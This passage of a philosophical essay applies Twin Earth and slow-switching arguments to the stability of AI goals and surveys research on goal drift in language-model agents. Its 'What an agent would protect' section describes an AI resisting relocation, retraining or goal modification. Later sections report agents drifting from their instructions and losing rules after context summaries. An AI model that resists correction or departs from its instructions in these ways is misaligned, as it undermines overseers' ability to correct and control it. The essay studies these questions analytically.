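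Instead of relying on records, anyone who has the weights can run a fresh copy with two pipes and see what it does. But they can't do this for every site where a copy might one day work, and a mock-up may leave out a detail that matters. Some policies did well in simulation but badly on a physical robot because the simulation left out such a detail.

### A mouse that looks for something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason they give is that any goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tester could separate these by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but could then ask whether the mouse wants cheese now or would accept it later. The laboratory report is limited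 in the same way, because it separates water from B's liquid but not clean water from water in general.

They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, it can still be directed towards cheese, because an agent's goal depends partly on its environment and not only on what is encoded inside it. If this externalist claim is right, a choice test could mislead. Offered white cheese or a yellow sponge, the mouse would presumably run to the sponge. A tester might conclude that its goal was yellow things, while someone who judges by training history could say that it wanted cheese and made a mistake.

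To tell these apart, the tester should let the mouse discover the difference. If it bites the sponge and chooses the white cheese next time, the second choice is better evidence about its goal than the first. But the glug objection then applies again, because the bite may have taught the mouse to care about something other than colour.

If a system completely encoded its goals, one might hope to read them from its weights. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. Each task used its own pair of bell-shaped distributions, and a straight boundary could separate the groups. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, the classifiers did no better than chance.

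Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because different weights can serve the same goal. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job, although a linear and a non-linear classifier both failed. A simpler check would have been to run each network on points from both tasks. The set it sorted well would normally reveal which task it had learned. If so, the weights do determine which task the network learned, and the classifiers just couldn't extract that information.

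The result shows very little about large models. These networks only sorted points and took no actions, so on Butlin's account they had no goals. The classifiers were also given only weights, whereas researchers who study large models usually examine activations, which show what a model is doing with a particular input. A better classifier would not help with twins either, because it would give two identical sets of weights the same label even if they came from separate training runs with different liquids.

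### What each result supports

The table assumes that the copies at both sites have passed the check that they can use the laboratory report.

| Result | What the tester may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The copy at B chooses water, however the engineers inform it | "Water" describes its goal better than "the local liquid", so it probably shares a goal with the copy at A | Whether the goal was already that specific before the test |
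| Each copy chooses the liquid that its own site has always supplied | The copies follow the same rule, "whatever this site supplies" | Whether to count this as one goal or two |
| Each copy chooses evenly between the liquids | Nothing suggests that the copies' goals concern different liquids | Whether the goal is a gauge reading or any suitable liquid |
| The choice changes with the wording of the report | The copy has no settled preference between the liquids | Whether a broader description of its goal fits |
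| A copy scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect | Its behaviour there provides no evidence for that goal | Whether it has the goal anyway |
| Two reward functions are at zero distance under one site's dynamics | They recommend the same behaviour at that site | Whether they agree anywhere else |
| A classifier cannot identify a task from the weights | That classifier failed on those networks | Whether another method would succeed |

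If a robot uses both pipes equally, the engineers need another test. They can add a lever that lifts the float without letting any liquid into the tank. If the robot pulls the lever as readily as it opens a valve, its goal probably concerns the reading. If it ignores the lever but keeps using both pipes equally, its goal more likely concerns liquid of some kind.

More trials won't settle the case in the second row, because internalists and externalists would predict the same choices and disagree only about how to count the goals. The tester should therefore report the rule the copies follow and which liquid it picks out at each site.

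## What each standard implies for goal stability

Suppose the managers of site A send their tank robot to site B and want it to arrive with the same goal. They could compare checksums of its weights before and after the move. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if even one weight had changed. A match is therefore excellent evidence that the weights are intact, but whether it also shows that the goal is intact depends on the standard.

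If internal state determines the goal, the matching checksum is most of the evidence the managers need. The robot's standing goal is the one it has from day to day, rather than a passing aim such as opening the valve now. It survives any move as long as nobody alters the weights, the program, the instructions or the stored memory. The outcome the robot pursues can still change, because on this standard its goal is roughly a tank full of whatever liquid the site normally supplies. Managers who need drinking water at B won't get it from this robot, even though its goal hasn't changed.

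If present surroundings determine the goal, moving the robot can change its goal even if every weight stays the same, so the checksum is no evidence of whether the goal has changed. Engineers could also load weights from a new training run without changing the goal, as long as the robot kept filling the same tank from the same pipe. To check that the goal is stable under this standard, they would have to inspect the robot's surroundings, including the pipe.

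If training history determines the goal, moving the robot doesn't change the goal, because the move doesn't alter how the robot's weights came about. The checksum helps indirectly by identifying the file, whose training records show which liquid the robot trained on. Further training at B may change the goal, and perhaps years of feedback could too, even if the weights never change.

### Slow switching

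Many externalists think that moving a person to a new environment gradually changes what their thoughts are about. In 1988 Burge described someone who is moved from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), the usual view is that his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth at first. As he keeps using the word around Twin Earth's XYZ and talking to the locals about it, the word comes to refer to XYZ over time. His thoughts change too, but nothing feels different to him, so he can't discover the change by introspection.

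Something similar may happen to travellers on Earth. In British English, "chicory" means what Americans call "endive", and vice versa. An American who can't tell the two salad greens apart may, after years in Britain, start using each word with its British meaning without noticing.

Similarly, suppose a robot received 10,000 training updates at site A and now receives 500 a week at site B, where it goes on learning. After 20 weeks, each site has contributed half the updates, but it would be arbitrary to say that the robot's goal changed at that point. If only the latest 5,000 updates count, because later training tends to overwrite earlier training, B's share reaches half after 5 weeks. If each update counts in proportion to how far it moves the weights, and an update at B moves them half as far as one at A, B's share reaches half after 40 weeks. No theory of content gives a reason to prefer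 one of these measures, or to treat one half as the threshold.

The philosopher Jane Heal raised the same difficulty about people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*. Asked in his first few days what he meant by "water", the traveller would give a mixed list, including what is in this glass, what he bathed in last week and what he skated on last winter. Some of these are XYZ and some are H2O. Heal suggests that a switch is a change in which samples set the standard for what counts as water. After a while, the standard comes from samples on the new planet that the traveller remembers and can recognise again.

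For a robot, the speed of the switch depends on what counts as a remembered sample. If only the readings in its context count, and the context holds ten minutes of readings, then ten minutes after the robot arrives in B, every sample comes from B. If the samples that shaped its weights also count, and the weights never change, the samples from A never drop out. The switch is slow only for a robot that keeps learning or whose memory fills up gradually.

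Philosophers also disagree about which concepts the traveller ends up with. A concept of XYZ may replace his concept of water, he may have both, or he may have a single concept that covers either liquid. What counts as success for the robot depends on which of these happens. If a goal about B's liquid has replaced the old one, a tank of real water at B is a failure, but if the goal now covers either liquid, a tank of either is a success.

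The philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposes interpreting the traveller by his current surroundings unless there is a reason not to. One reason could be that he has only just arrived. Another could be that he means to report a particular event from before the move, especially if he would reject the new interpretation on learning about the switch. For a robot, the choice test with the laboratory report can check whether it would reject the new interpretation.

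### Asking the robot whether its goal has changed

Suppose the robot's controller includes a language model, and after a year the managers at B ask the robot whether its goal is still the same. It replies that its goal is, and always has been, to keep the tank full of water.

Burge thinks a switched person still knows what he is thinking. The judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" contains the thought it is about, so "water" means the same thing in both, and the judgement can't be false. If the robot's language works the same way, its word "water" will refer to whatever liquid its current thought is about, at either site.

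This doesn't help the managers much. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explains the philosopher Paul Boghossian's objection that judging that you have a standing state, such as a desire, doesn't make it true that you have it. Someone who thinks "I want to learn Greek" is thinking about Greek but may not want to learn it. The robot's goal is also a standing state, so even if its report must be about the right liquid, the report could be wrong about what the robot works to keep in the tank.

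The managers also asked about a change, which requires a comparison with the past. Boghossian argued in 1989 that slow switching causes trouble for such comparisons. Kraay's *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (2002) sets out the argument. If a person forgets nothing, he still knows later whatever he knew earlier. The traveller has forgotten nothing, yet after the switch he doesn't know that he used to have thoughts about water, because he no longer has the concept. Boghossian concludes that the traveller didn't know what he was thinking even at the time.

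Externalists have disputed every step. Peter Ludlow holds that a memory's content depends on where the person recalls it, so the traveller's memories of water become memories about XYZ. This can be useful, since someone who learned on Earth that he could drown in water will remember, in effect, that he can drown in XYZ. Kraay objects that such a memory is a false record of what the traveller used to think. Anthony Brueckner says that losing the concept is a way of forgetting. Kraay replies that a switch is more like a botched lobotomy, after which we wouldn't say the patient had merely forgotten things. Burge answers that memory preserves the old content and that the traveller gains a concept without losing one. Kraay prefers this view because it at least allows memory to function.

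Suppose the robot can read a log entry from its first day at site A, "Goal: keep the tank full of water." On Ludlow's view, when the robot reads the entry after the switch, both the entry and its current goal are about B's liquid, so it finds no difference. On Burge's view, the entry may still be about H2O while the goal is now about B's liquid. But the words are the same, so the robot will still answer that nothing has changed. Externalists generally concede that introspection can't reveal whether a thought is about water or its twin, which is what the managers need to know.

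Many externalists add that people don't normally need to rule out a switch. A driver can know there is a barn beside the road without checking that it isn't a painted front, as long as painted fronts aren't a realistic possibility there. This defence is weaker for the robot, because engineers do move copies between sites. Telling the robot that it has moved may not be enough. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes someone who learns that he has been switched several times but not when, and so can't tell what last year's thoughts were about. With delivery dates and a chemical analysis of both supplies, the robot could give a better answer, but it would be using the same evidence as any inspector.

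The mix-up can also lead to bad reasoning. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* discusses Boghossian's example of Peter, who has moved to Twin Earth and has both concepts. He sees "water" in a lake, remembers "water" in a lake on Earth, and concludes that there is water in both. The word changes meaning between the two premises, and he couldn't discover the fallacy by introspection. Similarly, a tank robot might recall from its records at A that people can safely drink water, identify the liquid in B's tank as "water", and offer a visitor a glass. Internalists take Peter's case as a sign that wide content fails to capture how he reasons, since he treats the two concepts as one.

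### What an agent would protect

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all capable AI systems will try to stop anyone from modifying their utility functions, though he discussed some exceptions. He reasoned that a system whose goal is to keep tanks full can predict that it would fill fewer of them if engineers gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

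To keep its goal stable, the robot would need to protect whatever determines that goal. If its internal state determines the goal, the robot should guard its weights, instructions and memory, but it can let people move it anywhere. If its present surroundings do, it should resist relocation and guard the pipe, but it could let engineers rewrite its weights as long as the result still filled the tank with water. If its training history does, it should resist further training. It would have less reason to guard the records of its training, because burning them wouldn't change that history or the goal, though it would make the goal harder for people to work out.

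A robot could decide what to resist without choosing between these theories. If it wants water in the tank and can tell that B's pipe carries something else, it will predict that moving to B would leave the tank without water. That gives it a reason to resist, whether the move would change its goal or only stop it from achieving the goal. If it can't tell the liquids apart, it will predict a full tank and see no reason to resist. Slow switching could therefore change the goal of a system that guards its goals carefully, because the system can't detect the threat. A robot that wants only whatever liquid the site supplies loses nothing by moving.

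Some philosophers reject the reasoning behind Omohundro's claim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rational agents have no general need to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer needs to serve it. This is a fair objection to the idea that changing one's goals is irrational, but it does less to show that AI systems won't resist such changes. On the evening before the move, the robot's goal is still to get water, and if engineers built it to choose whatever action leads to the most water, it will choose to stay.

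### When the agent's model of the world changes

A twin case leaves the robot's internal state alone and changes what is outside it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied nearly the opposite case, in which the world stays the same but the agent comes to understand it differently. The paper's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the goal no longer has a definite meaning within the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the set of things and states that a model contains.

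His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are really five places. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a translation between the two models that makes each as good as possible at predicting the other's movements and sensor readings. A search program tried ten random starting points, and the best translation it found was this:

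| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value under the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right-hand end, as expected. Other goals translate less neatly. If the goal had been to stand in place 2 of the old model, place 2 of the new model would have a value of 1 and place 3, the middle, a value of about 0.5. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and says it would take too much computation for large models.

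Suppose a tank robot's model contains only "clear liquid", and the robot then learns chemistry and replaces this with two entries, one for water and one for B's liquid. If both respond to the valve the same way and give the same sensor readings, de Blanc's method should match both to the old entry, so either liquid would satisfy the goal. His method uses only the structure of the two models, so it ignores which liquid the robot trained on. Someone who judges by training history could object that the goal was water all along and that the robot has only now learned to recognise it.

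De Blanc also considers defining the goal entirely by sensor readings, which stay the same however the agent's model changes. The tank robot's goal would then be about the gauge. Such a goal would survive both an ontological crisis and a move to B. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and a reading is only a stand-in for that.

### Goal drift with fixed weights

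Language-model agents can start to pursue something different even when their weights stay the same and nobody moves them to a new environment. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The model then received emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

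Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget the model spent on the right stocks when it was under the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the models to completely ignore the other objective reduced the drift a great deal.

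In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit before returning to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no drifting purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 simulated quarters of chasing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This caused much less drift, so length wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies. The models seem to continue whatever pattern appears in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

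Newer models resist pressure better but can continue drift that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in models from 2025 given the profit goal under similar pressure. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in the instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps but left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

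Values from training can also lead an agent to depart from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for keeping it. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was violating the instruction in every run. It drifted far less when it was told to prioritise security and the comments contained arguments for speed.

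An agent may also lose part of its instructions. When a long task fills the context, the software usually has the model write a summary and continue from that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Test scores barely changed for the models with the largest contexts, so the scores alone would not reveal the loss.

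This drift differs from the Twin Earth effect because the context is part of a copy's internal state. An agent that has read 30 steps of bad trading is in a different state from one that hasn't, so internalists and externalists can agree that the two may pursue different things, even with the same weights, training and surroundings. The difference also shows in what the agents buy, and restarting the agent with its original instructions and an empty history removes that cause of drift. In a twin case, the copies' internal states and behaviour match, and clearing the context of the robot at B would not change the liquid in the pipe.

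Asking the agent what its goal is also works better for detecting this kind of drift than for detecting a slow switch, since a slow-switched robot would give the same answer before and after the switch. Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of the test, and the answers largely matched the drift scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs.

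Some of this drift may be incompetence rather than a change of goal. In tests by Menon and colleagues, several models failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held, which the paper counts as drift, even though they identified the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money.

### Steps for moving a system

Someone who has to move a system can deal with most of these problems without deciding which theory of content is right.

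1. Name the kind of thing that the goal should concern, precisely enough to settle likely disputes. "Clear liquid" would allow coolant, and "water" would allow dirty water, so the managers may need to specify "drinking water". For an agent that pays suppliers, the kind might be money in the firm's live account.

2. List the look-alikes at the new site, meaning anything there that the system can't distinguish from the intended kind. This takes instruments or records that the system doesn't have, such as a chemical analysis of the supply. For the payment agent, the list should include any practice account that accepts the same commands.

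3. Decide which outcome counts as success at the new site. If B's managers want coolant, a tank of coolant is a success and the robot may need no changes. If they want water, they should fix the supply or add a sensor that can detect the difference.

4. Retest the system after the move by giving it a choice between the intended kind and the look-alikes, along with the information it needs to tell them apart. The test should use the system in the form in which it will work. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found strikingly different priorities in the two formats, so an interview with the robot's language model is a poor substitute for a trial with two pipes.

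One test on arrival isn't enough for a system with a long context, since GPT-5 mini would have passed a check on its first task. The managers should test again after weeks of work and keep the essential rules in a file that the software reloads after every summary. They should also test a fresh copy at the same site with the original instructions. If the fresh copy chooses water and the long-running copy doesn't, the cause is probably something the long-running copy has stored or read since it arrived.
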